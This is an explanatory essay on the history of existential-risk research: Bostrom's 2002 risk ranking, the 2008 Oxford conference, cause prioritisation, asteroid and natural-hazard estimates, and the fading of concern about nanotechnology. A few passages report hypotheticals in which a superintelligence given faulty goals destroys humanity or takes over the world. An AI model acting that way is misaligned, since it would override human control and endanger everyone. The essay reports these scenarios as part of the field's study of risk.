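# How artificial intelligence came to dominate existential-risk research

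## The field and its list of dangers in the 2000s

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, including their causes, their likelihood and ways to prevent them. It is a small field of university centres, charities and think tanks. In the 2000s, its members worked from a list of dangers that included artificial intelligence, nuclear war, asteroids, engineered pandemics (caused by deliberately designed or modified pathogens) and molecular nanotechnology (the proposed use of programmable molecular machines to build products atom by atom). By 2023, most of the field's new money went to AI, and many of its people worked on it.

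Scientific worry about human extinction is older than the field. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) traces it to the atomic bomb. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and its Doomsday Clock followed two years later. Environmental fears grew in the 1960s and 1970s. In the early 1980s, the nuclear winter hypothesis combined the two concerns by proposing that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cause harvests to fail around the world. These scientists mostly studied one danger at a time. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) divides the field's history into three "waves". It dates the first wave, and the field proper, to a 2002 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, because he treated all such dangers as a single subject.

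### Existential and global catastrophic risk

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one that, if realised, would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The second half of the definition includes outcomes that people would survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a world tyranny that nobody can overthrow.

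Global catastrophic risk is a looser and wider term. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, applied it to any risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A disaster that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage is too small to count, while one that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage does count. They saw no need to set an exact threshold between the two. The Black Death, the 1918 influenza and both world wars qualify, so global catastrophes have happened many times. Existential risks are the small and extreme subset from which humanity could not recover, and so could not learn by trial and error.

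Nuclear war belongs near the top of a list of global catastrophes, but on a list of existential risks it may rank below machines that nobody has yet built. At a conference in Oxford in July 2008, Joseph Cirincione of the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation concerned with nuclear weapons, estimated that a war using most of the American and Russian arsenals would immediately kill 105 to 230 million Americans and 28 to 56 million Russians. Yet according to *The End of Humanity*, a dispatch from the conference in Reason magazine, the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism accepted that neither could cause human extinction. The reporter put AI and nanotechnology among the dangers that could.

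An example with invented figures shows how counting future people can reverse the ranking of two dangers. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people and from which the rest recover, and a 1% chance of an AI that kills everybody, which in 2008 meant nearly 7 billion people. The war is worse by expected deaths, with 100 million against a little under 70 million for the AI. But extinction would also prevent all future people from being born. According to Beard and Torres, the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that some 500 trillion people could still live if humanity lasted another 10 million years. A 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 5 trillion lives, which makes the AI the worse danger by a factor of 50,000.

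The example assumes that humanity would recover from a nuclear war, which Bostrom had not been willing to assume. In 2002 he counted all-out nuclear war as an existential risk because nobody could be sure it would leave survivors. Its effects on the climate were poorly understood, later arms races might produce larger arsenals than those of the Cold War, and survivors reduced to stone-age conditions might die out.

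### Bostrom's list of 2002

Bostrom sorted existential risks by their outcome. "Bangs" are sudden disasters that cause extinction. In "crunches" humanity lives on but never reaches a more advanced, "posthuman" stage, in "shrieks" it reaches only a narrow and poor version of that stage, and in "whimpers" an advanced civilisation slowly loses whatever made it valuable. The bangs are the nearest thing the early field had to a ranking of extinction dangers. In his order they were:

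1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear holocaust
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity is living without knowing it
4. badly programmed superintelligence, meaning a machine whose intellect far exceeds the human
5. a genetically engineered biological agent
6. accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or "gray goo"
7. something unforeseen
8. physics disasters, for example in a particle accelerator
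9. naturally occurring disease
10. asteroid or comet impact
11. runaway global warming

He wrote that he had tried to rank them roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, but that he meant the ordering "more to provide a basis for further discussion than to make any firm assertions". He gave no probabilities for individual entries, so readers cannot tell whether he thought the first was slightly more likely than the fourth or a hundred times more likely. His only figure was for existential disasters of all kinds combined. In his subjective opinion, it would be misguided to put that probability below 25%.

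Bostrom put nanotechnology first because he thought it would favour attack over defence. Mature molecular machines might include bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on organic matter, and he expected such robots to be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against them. Governments would also find them harder to control than nuclear weapons, since making them would take no rare isotopes or large, conspicuous factories. If only states had the technology, he feared an arms race in which each side had reason to strike first.

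Bostrom ranked superintelligence fourth and gave it one paragraph. He argued that its makers might mistakenly give it goals that led it to destroy humanity. If told to solve a mathematical problem, for example, it might turn the whole solar system into a calculating device. He ranked engineered disease just below and cited a laboratory result. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones, and the work had quickly appeared in the open literature. Asteroids came near the bottom, although the evidence about them was the firmest. A body a kilometre or more across strikes the Earth about once every half a million years, but it would probably take a larger one to cause extinction. With enough warning, people could perhaps divert such a body.

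AI mattered somewhat more in the paper than its fourth place suggests. Superintelligence also appears twice among the shrieks, once as a flawed machine that takes over and carries out its faulty goals, and once as a tool that a small group uses to rule the world. Bostrom gave the shrieks as a class "substantial probability". But he wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because it could advise on policy and speed up work on defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. His most drastic proposal also concerned nanotechnology. If a state refused controls on molecular assemblers and persuasion failed, he thought others might have to attack it first. In 2002 he therefore saw nanotechnology as the more urgent problem and AI as partly a remedy for it.

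### The organisations

Two organisations active in the 2000s each concentrated on one technology. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-profit. Yudkowsky was at first an enthusiast for self-improving machines and came to argue for mathematical research on how to make them "friendly". The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix represented at Oxford, studied the consequences of molecular manufacturing. According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), it also co-sponsored a second conference on global catastrophic risks, in California in November 2008.

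The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom established at Oxford in 2005, had a broader remit, and the subject was one of its four linked research programmes, according to its *Global Catastrophic Risks* website. The other organisations important to this history date from the 2010s. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank under Seth Baum, works across the whole range of dangers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that awards grants and campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, looks for ways to produce food after a catastrophe that blocks sunlight or stops industry.

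Few of these people were hostile to technology. Beard and Bronson note that many of the research centres grew out of the conviction that humanity needed transformative technologies to reach a safer and better future, and so had to learn how to develop them safely. That helps to explain why technologies that did not yet exist were so prominent in their work from the start.

### Oxford, July 2008

The FHI's conference ran from 17 to 20 July 2008 at Oxford's Saïd Business School and opened with the launch of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book. Its programme of 21 lectures gives a fair picture of the field's interests at the time. Saturday began with three lectures on asteroids, comets and exploding stars, which took a little over two hours in all. After lunch, an astrophysicist described the far future of a dying universe, a virologist spoke about the influenza of 1918, and a biologist discussed the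 misuse of biotechnology. The day finished with two hours on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism.

The Sunday morning session, "Unintended Consequences", covered AI and molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky had fifty minutes on AI, and Treder and Phoenix then had forty-five on molecular manufacturing. Reason magazine reported on both talks. Yudkowsky argued that a machine able to rewrite its own program could improve itself very fast, and that at a million times human speed it would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He said humanity would get one attempt at making such a machine friendly. Treder and Phoenix described desktop factories that could make almost any product, including weapons, from simple raw materials. They warned of first strikes, mass unemployment and world dictatorship, and expected the technology within a couple of decades. In both talks, the speakers reasoned from what a machine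 that did not exist ought to be able to do.

The other subjects in the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) were even more varied. A physicist discussed fears about new particle accelerators, and an insurance specialist discussed computer models of catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson proposed refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild society. James Hughes and Steve Rayner discussed the psychology and social conditions that make prophecies of doom believable.

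Lecture time is a poor guide to what the organisers feared most. Astronomers could fill a morning because they had data on craters. Bostrom and Cirkovic similarly warned that the number of pages their book gave to a risk did not measure its seriousness, and that their selection leaned towards smaller risks that scientists had studied more. The book had one chapter on AI and one on nanotechnology. Bostrom told Patterson (2008), in *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, that nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics, despotism and social collapse ranked high in the near to medium term. He named advanced nanotechnology and superintelligent machines separately, as risks from technologies still to come. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported an informal poll in which attendees gave their own probabilities.

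### Effective altruism and the choice of causes

A field that covers everything from supernovae to viruses has to decide where to put its effort. Bostrom and Cirkovic gave this as one reason to study the risks together, because people who studied them singly might become "unduly fixated on the one or two dangers" that had caught people's imagination at the time. They offered no formal method for comparing the dangers. Much of the field later took its method from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The movement grew quickly after 2009 and came to supply much of the field's money and staff.

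Many effective altruists came to hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Estimates of how many people could live in the future link this view to existential risk, and Bostrom's were far larger than Sagan's. He estimated in 2003 that the stars of the local supercluster of galaxies could support 10^23 human lives per century, or 10^38 if simulated minds count. If such lives have value, even relatively small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value, as Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

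The argument depends on whether the absence of people who might have lived is a loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. On his view, most of the future lives in these estimates don't count, and the reasons for preventing extinction are mainly the deaths of the living. Even for someone who counts those future lives, their number is not by itself a reason to prioritise AI, because a pandemic or a comet that killed everyone would prevent the same lives. Longtermism ranks extinction risks above other problems, but choosing among them also depends on how likely each is and what anyone can do about it.

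For that choice effective altruists use three criteria. Importance is how much is at stake. Neglectedness is how little others do about the problem, and tractability is how much extra effort would achieve. A common way to combine them is to multiply:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

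The factors stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness respectively, and the intermediate units cancel. Neglectedness can outweigh the other two. An extra million dollars is a 10% increase for a problem that receives 10 million a year, but a 0.01% increase for one that receives 10 billion. With these hypothetical budgets, the better-funded problem would have to score a thousand times higher on the other two factors combined to match the first. A funder can therefore support work on AI risk while believing that nuclear war is the more likely disaster. Neglectedness falls as funding grows, so a cause that was a good use of money when hardly anyone worked on it may not remain one.

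Saying that AI "dominates" the field can mean that experts give it the highest probability of causing extinction, that it receives the most money, that the most people work on it, or that it is the subject of the most papers. These measures can differ, because donors who look for neglected problems deliberately depart from a ranking by probability, and academics tend to publish where there are data and established journals. The measures already differed in the 2000s, when superintelligence was fourth of eleven on Bostrom's list, had its own organisation, and was the subject of one lecture in 21 at Oxford.

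## What surveys and the fossil record showed about asteroids and other natural hazards

In 2002, Bostrom put asteroid and comet impacts tenth on a list of eleven existential risks. Astronomers were then still searching for many of the large objects that pass near the Earth, and they have since found nearly all the large asteroids. In 2019, three Oxford researchers used the age of the human species to estimate an upper limit on the combined risk of extinction from all natural causes, including any that nobody has discovered.

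### The search for large asteroids

Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them within 1.3 times the Earth's average distance from the Sun. The damage they can do depends mostly on their size. According to a table adapted from NASA in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Mani, Erwin and Johnson, 2023), an asteroid 140 metres across devastates a region about once every 20,000 years. One a kilometre across, which might cause a global catastrophe, hits about every 700,000 years, and one 10 kilometres across, large enough to cause a mass extinction, hits about every 100 million years.

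The search for near-Earth objects began in earnest after geologists discovered the Chicxulub crater in Mexico. An object about 10 kilometres wide formed the crater 66 million years ago, and the dinosaurs died out, except for the ancestors of birds. According to Works in Progress' *Asteroid spotting* (2021), the discovery led the US Congress to direct NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across. NASA and other space agencies began the international search, known as Spaceguard, in 1994 and reached the goal in 2011, though Mani and colleagues say that astronomers had passed 90% by 2010.

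A survey moves no asteroids, but it changes what people can reasonably expect. Once astronomers have found an object, they can calculate its orbit and see whether it will hit the Earth. So far they have found no large asteroid on course to do so in the coming century, which leaves only the undiscovered ones to worry about:

risk for the next century = risk in an average century × share of objects not yet found

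The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning in *The Precipice* (2020). In an average century, the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across hits the Earth is about 1 in 6,000. Astronomers have found about 95% of these asteroids, so the chance for the next century is 5% of the average, or 1 in 120,000. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, gives the average as about 1 in 5,000, which would make the chance for the next century 1 in 100,000. Scientific American's *Threatening Asteroids* describes an earlier stage of the search, when astronomers had found just over 700 kilometre-size bodies, or about 75% of the total. Ord's average would then have left a risk of 1 in 24,000.

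Ord estimates the chance of an impact by an asteroid 10 kilometres or more across at 1 in 1.5 million in an average century, but 1 in 150 million in the next century. Astronomers have probably found all asteroids of this size, and the small remaining risk comes from doubt about their models of how many exist.

The calculation probably overstates the damage the undiscovered asteroids could do, because it treats them as typical of their class when most are at the small end, where objects are harder to see. It also leaves out comets, which spend most of their time far from the Sun, where telescopes can hardly detect them. Newberry, following Ord, estimates that comets add a risk of roughly 1 in 120,000 per century.

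The inventory of the largest asteroids has changed little since Ord wrote. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of December 2025* (2025) lists 873 known asteroids larger than a kilometre, with an estimated 50 left to find, so astronomers have found just under 95%. They have made less progress with smaller ones. NASA counts 11,343 larger than 140 metres and estimates that about 14,000 more remain, and the European Space Agency's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* puts the share found between 100 and 300 metres at only about 30%. Asteroids of these smaller sizes could destroy a city or a region, but they do not threaten extinction. ESA's *Newsletter February 2026* (2026) counts 1,905 objects on its risk list, but most of them are very small and usually have much less than a 1% chance of hitting Earth.

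This success also made asteroids a poorer use of the next dollar. Newberry estimates that detection had cost about $600 million. He assumes that an impact would kill 1.9 billion people and that early warning would give a 1 in 20 chance of preventing those deaths. At the average risk he uses, detection saved one life in expectation for every $31,600 spent. He estimates that finding the remaining asteroids would cost $1.2 billion, or about $75,000 per life, but the second figure omits the 1 in 20 chance. Including it raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life, nearly fifty times the cost of the earlier detection. The numbers are rough, and the 1 in 20 is a placeholder. Still, an effective altruist looking for neglected problems would have had little reason to choose this one, particularly as NASA's planetary defence budget had grown from $4 million in 2004 to $150 million in 2019. Works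 in Progress asked whether to do more and answered "Probably not."

A defence against asteroids must be able to deflect them as well as find them. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and changed its path, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that no deflection system is ready for use. Some researchers hesitate to build one because a state could also use it to push an asteroid towards the Earth.

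### The length of the human record

Astronomers can count asteroids, but nobody can list every natural hazard, because some may be unknown. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) instead estimated how high the total natural risk could be, given how long humans have already survived. If the risk had been 1% per century, *Homo sapiens* would have had about two chances in a billion of surviving the 2,000 centuries it has existed.

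Their model assumes a constant chance of extinction, r, in each year. The chance of surviving T years is then exp(−rT). Anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so they took T to be 200,000. If r were 1 in 14,000, then rT would be about 14, and the chance of surviving this long would be about one in a million. If r were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten. An earlier starting date gives a tighter limit:

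| Starting point | Years survived | Annual risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of surviving so long | Annual risk that gives a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The chances at the head of the last two columns are chances that humans would have survived at a given annual risk, not probabilities that the risk was that high. If the annual risk had been 1 in 14,000, humans would have had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. The probability that the risk really was that high also depends on what one thought before looking at the fossils. The safest limit, 1 in 14,000 a year, comes to about 0.7% per century, which is far above Ord's figures for asteroids, but it covers all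 natural hazards together.

### The problem of the surviving observer

One objection to this argument is that the risk may have been high and humans were lucky. Anyone who looks back at their own species' history will find that it survived, however dangerous that history was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a second event to the model, in which a species becomes able to study its own past, for example by developing language or science. Suppose a species usually goes extinct after 1,000 years and usually takes a million years to reach this step. The few species that reached it before dying out would have done so unusually fast, so they would look back on a history of about 1,000 years, whereas humans look back on 200,000. A long history is therefore still evidence of low risk. Even when the researchers made the step extremely slow, the strictest limit only moved from about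 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

The argument fails if intelligent observers need a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years to develop. Every observer would then see a long history, so its length would not be evidence about the risk. The researchers considered this implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. At least some groups therefore developed much faster than others, which is reasonable evidence against a fixed timetable, though it doesn't rule one out.

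Other species provide a better check, because humans could still be around to record their extinctions. The highest fossil estimate the researchers cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or an annual chance of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. The median species in the human family tree lasted about 970,000 years, after correction for gaps in the fossil record. Palaeontologists have also identified 18 mass extinctions of varying severity in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. These figures all imply annual rates below the 1 in 14,000 limit, most far below it.

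### Baum's objection

Seth Baum of GCRI accepted the arithmetic but disputed its relevance. He argued in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) that natural hazards may have stayed the same for 200,000 years, but the societies exposed to them have changed completely. Small bands of foragers did not depend on power grids or international food trade. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and its present global form is much younger, so most of the human past provides no evidence about whether today's civilisation would survive such hazards.

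Solar storms are Baum's clearest example. For nearly all of history they harmed nobody. The storm of 1859 disrupted telegraphs, and published estimates of how often storms that large occur range from once a century to once every 500 years. A similar storm today could damage electricity networks and satellites, and some estimates put the cost in the trillions of dollars. A storm could also help start a war. In 1967 one interfered with an American early-warning radar site in Alaska, and US forces suspected Soviet jamming ahead of an attack. Small asteroids could do the same. Baum counted seven cases between 1990 and 2018 in which an asteroid exploding in the atmosphere or hitting the ground prompted some military reaction.

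Baum also questioned the focus on extinction. How much this matters depends on how bad a collapse of civilisation would be in the long run compared with extinction. If survivors would almost certainly rebuild, as Bostrom and Ord think, natural hazards remain a minor concern. But if they might not rebuild, events that humans have survived many times could be serious existential risks. Baum did not estimate the chance of recovery or the total risk, and he called his conclusions tentative.

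The two sides are closer on extinction itself than they seem. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their limit covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and they mention that someone could mistake an asteroid for a nuclear attack. They point out that if modern conditions pushed a natural risk to more than twice their limit, most of that risk would come from human activity. By that reasoning, an asteroid that sets off a nuclear war is largely a nuclear risk. Baum sees such cases as a reason to stop dividing risks into natural and human-made ones. He has the stronger case on collapse, because 200,000 years without a civilisation cannot show that civilisations are hard to destroy.

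### Supervolcanoes

A super-eruption throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. Its sulphur gases form droplets high in the atmosphere that reflect sunlight, cool the Earth and may cause harvests to fail. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an older estimate that super-eruptions happen once in 1.1 million years and a newer one of once in 17,000 years. The newer estimate implies a chance of about 1 in 170 per century, about 35 times Ord's average for an impact by an asteroid 1 to 10 kilometres across.

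Nobody can bring that number down the way astronomers did for asteroids. Astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit to predict where it will be decades from now. Geologists can't work out when a volcano will erupt from knowing where it is. They can improve their estimate of the average rate and watch for warning signs, but they can't declare the next hundred years safe. Mani and colleagues think volcano monitoring is well behind planetary defence and that many forecasts underestimate the danger. They also warn about smaller eruptions. One the size of Tambora in 1815, which left Europe 1 to 2 °C cooler the following summer, may have a one in six chance of happening this century.

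Supervolcanoes rank low as an extinction risk mainly because humans have survived them. The largest eruption of the past two million years was at Toba in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers have argued that it nearly wiped out humanity, but archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it. *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)* gives estimates of the cooling that range from 0.8 to 18 °C, with the best ones around 1 to 2 °C. It also puts the world's food reserves at only about six months and says that billions could starve after such an eruption. Human survival of Toba is therefore good evidence about the risk of extinction but not about the risk of collapse, as Baum's argument would predict.

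### From natural to human-made risks

In a preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the astronomer Martin Rees wrote that the worst threats to humanity are no longer natural ones, and that people cause or at least worsen them. The evidence on natural hazards shows that natural extinction risk is low, but the claim that human-made risk is higher needs separate evidence.

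Snyder-Beattie and colleagues roughly calculated the extinction risk from nuclear war using President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, the risk in that year alone was more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and Kennedy's odds were his personal impression. The researchers admit that estimates of human-made risk rely "far more on speculation".

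The question cannot be answered from the length of the record either. Baum uses a standard formula that puts the annual probability of an event that has never happened at 1/(3n), where n is the number of years without one. This gives about 2 in a million for natural extinction, with n at 200,000, and about 4 in a thousand for nuclear weapons, with n at 77 (1945 to 2022). Most of that gap comes from the short history of nuclear weapons, and the formula would give the same result for any other invention of 1945, even a harmless one. It gives no estimate for a machine that nobody has built, because n is zero.

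Someone could therefore accept all of this evidence and still rank nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, molecular nanotechnology or AI first. The evidence also explains little of the later shift towards AI, because Bostrom had already placed natural hazards near the bottom of his list nine years before NASA met its Spaceguard goal and seventeen years before Snyder-Beattie and colleagues published their limit.

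## Why molecular nanotechnology dropped off the list

In 2002 Bostrom put deliberate misuse of molecular nanotechnology first among the dangers that might cause extinction, and at Oxford in 2008 the subject got almost as much time as AI. It has since become a minor interest of the field. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises effective altruists on careers, rated it "potentially top depending on fit" in a 2022 version of its profile. The version on the charity's own website, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, rates it only "sometimes recommended", although both versions summarise the evidence in the same words. Astronomers lowered the estimated risk from asteroids by locating them. Nobody made a comparable measurement for nanotechnology, so the field's loss of interest needs another explanation.

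### Drexler's assemblers and nanofactories

The American engineer Eric Drexler introduced molecular nanotechnology to a wide public in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would bond atoms together in almost any stable pattern. Assemblers could also build more assemblers, so a few could quickly become trillions. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Rudy Baum, 2003) describes the world Drexler expected, with pollution-free manufacturing, settlements across the solar system and near-immortality. Drexler also wrote a chapter on the dangers, naming "thinking machines" and replicating assemblers as basic threats to life on Earth.

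His second technical proposal, in *Nanosystems* (1992), was more cautious. It replaced free-moving assemblers with desktop "nanofactories", in which conveyors and positioning devices would join molecules into small parts and the small parts into larger ones. The raw materials would be simple compounds of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and silicon, and a data file would specify the product, as in a 3D printer. Drexler later called this atomically precise manufacturing.

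In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler estimated how fast a nanofactory could make the parts for another one. If molecules move past a device at 10 centimetres a second, spaced a nanometre apart, it can perform 100 million reactions a second. He cut this to 1 million to allow for the factory's other tasks. A metre-sized nanofactory could then make the parts for a second one in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling. If assembly took no extra time, one factory would become a billion after 30 doublings, in a little over eight hours. All of these figures are theoretical, because nobody has built such a device.

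### Grey goo and weapons

Two dangers follow from these proposals. The first, "grey goo", is that self-replicating machines could escape control and turn living matter into copies of themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Drexler's 1986 warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The second is that people would use nanofactories to make weapons quickly and cheaply.

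Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought such fears to wide attention in 2000 with an essay in Wired, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". According to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), he was most worried about destructive self-replication in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought these technologies more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction, because nobody would need a massive research facility to use them, and he considered how the world might give some of them up. The Register called the essay well worth reading but doubted that a robotic world was possible within a lifetime, partly because of "the relative failure of artificial intelligence".

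Specialists considered deliberate abuse a greater danger than accidents before Joy wrote. *Unbounding the Future*, published in 1991, called accidents manageable and abuse by far the greater problem. Bostrom agreed in 2002, writing that engineers could prevent accidents by avoiding self-replication, keeping the machines in sealed environments, or making them depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. He added that a military programme might not take such precautions, just as safe reactors had not prevented a nuclear arms race.

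Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology gave a fuller argument in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014). Making grey goo would require shrinking a nanofactory until it was mobile and too small to clean up, then adding a computer and the means to gather and process materials. The result would have no practical use, whereas weapons, such as mosquito-like machines that inject a deadly substance, would have plenty of buyers. A factory that copied itself in a day could become a billion factories in a month, so a country with a small lead might soon have an overwhelming arsenal, and its rivals would have reason to attack before that happened. Phoenix thought deterrence might not prevent this, because the weapons would change too fast for either side to know what the other could do.

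"Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (Phoenix and Drexler, 2004) argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A nanofactory that makes another nanofactory still depends on people for materials, power and instructions, and cannot escape and feed on living things. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that systems without self-replication would also be simpler and more efficient, and complained that talk of grey goo had drawn attention away from strategic competition.

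Phoenix and Drexler's argument makes an accident seem much less likely, but it barely addresses Bostrom's leading scenario, in which somebody designs replicators and releases them on purpose. Phoenix told GiveWell that someone would probably try to make grey goo eventually. He and Drexler ranked that risk low mainly because they expected other weapons to come first.

### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought assemblers were physically impossible. He argued that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction, but fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space. He also thought the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger holding it and could not be released.

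In an exchange of letters in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, and the ordinary bonds within each molecule would hold its atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines of living cells, already build complicated molecules without fingers.

Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but argued that it limited what a machine could build. Enzymes work in water, so a machine that used them could make wood, flesh and bone, but not the steel, copper, aluminium or silicon crystals needed for a radio or a laser. Working without water would require an enzyme-like chemistry that scientists had failed to find in centuries of looking.

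Drexler chose a dry machine, using what he called "machine-phase" chemistry, in which conveyors would bring molecules together without a solvent. Keeping the molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. He calculated that the machine could perform about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches. If a set-up gave the wrong product, engineers could change the position or the neighbouring molecules, or choose a different product.

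Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together does produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one. The atoms have to follow a particular path through many dimensions, he argued, and a robot arm can move in only a few. He expected the reactions that would work reliably to form "a very, very short list", and he took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a sign that the idea could not work. He ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children with stories about nanobots.

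Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley's objection applied to a machine Drexler had not proposed. On dry chemistry, Smalley identified a real gap. Drexler had calculations but no working machine, and a design that depends on thousands of reliable reactions fails if only a handful can be made reliable. But Smalley had no proof that the number was so small, and his remark about a missing strategy shows only that Drexler had not yet made his case. According to The New Atlantis (2004), nobody had managed to sustain a scientific case against Drexler in the twelve years since he set out his ideas in detail, but this is weak support for him because few scientists had tried.

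### The reviews

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and Congress had ordered regular reviews of the federal nanotechnology programme. The first was the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), which included an assessment of whether his kind of manufacturing was feasible. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) summarises the four pages on the subject. The committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but it declined to rely on them because nobody could yet predict the range of reactions such systems might achieve, or their error rates, speed or efficiency. It found the question hard to judge because Drexler was calculating what future machines could do without running new experiments, as scientists ordinarily would, or planning to build anything soon, as engineers would. The committee left the question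 open and recommended funding for experiments.

In Britain, the Royal Society was more dismissive, reporting that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, and no interest from mainstream science or industry. Open Philanthropy noted that the relevant passages filled only two pages and relied on the exchange with Smalley, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of a Harvard chemist. The passages also seemed to be about the assemblers proposed in 1986, so it is unclear how far the criticism applies to nanofactories.

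Open Philanthropy, which later became the field's largest funder and is now called Coefficient Giving, based its "shallow investigation" of molecular nanotechnology mostly on conversations with five people. They generally thought some form of the technology was plausible in principle. The physicist Philip Moriarty thought it would work with only a limited range of materials. Richard Jones, also a physicist, saw no way to get from soft, water-based machines to the hard, dry ones in Drexler's design, though he could not rule it out. Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous version was possible within a decade if someone invested heavily and researchers agreed on a method. The other three expected it to take longer.

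Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof that molecular nanotechnology was feasible or infeasible. Its report relied heavily on Eric Drexler's views, and the author, Nick Beckstead, disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at the Future of Humanity Institute. Even so, the report concluded that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk.

### Why concern declined

None of these assessments showed that nanofactories were impossible, and no later work seems to have done so. In 2008, participants at Oxford gave nanotechnology weapons a 5% chance of causing extinction, and nobody appears to have published a newer estimate. Many scientists thought Drexler was wrong, and their scepticism probably discouraged others from taking up the subject. But no result comparable to the asteroid surveys had shown that the danger was small.

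Lack of progress is a better explanation. At Oxford, Phoenix and Treder had expected nanofactories within a couple of decades. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024), Shvydun, Bristot and Sato found that the technology was still at an early stage and that much of the writing on it was old and speculative. If the early forecasts had been right, there should have been clearer signs of progress by then, so it was reasonable to lower estimates of the chance of a disaster in the next decade or two.

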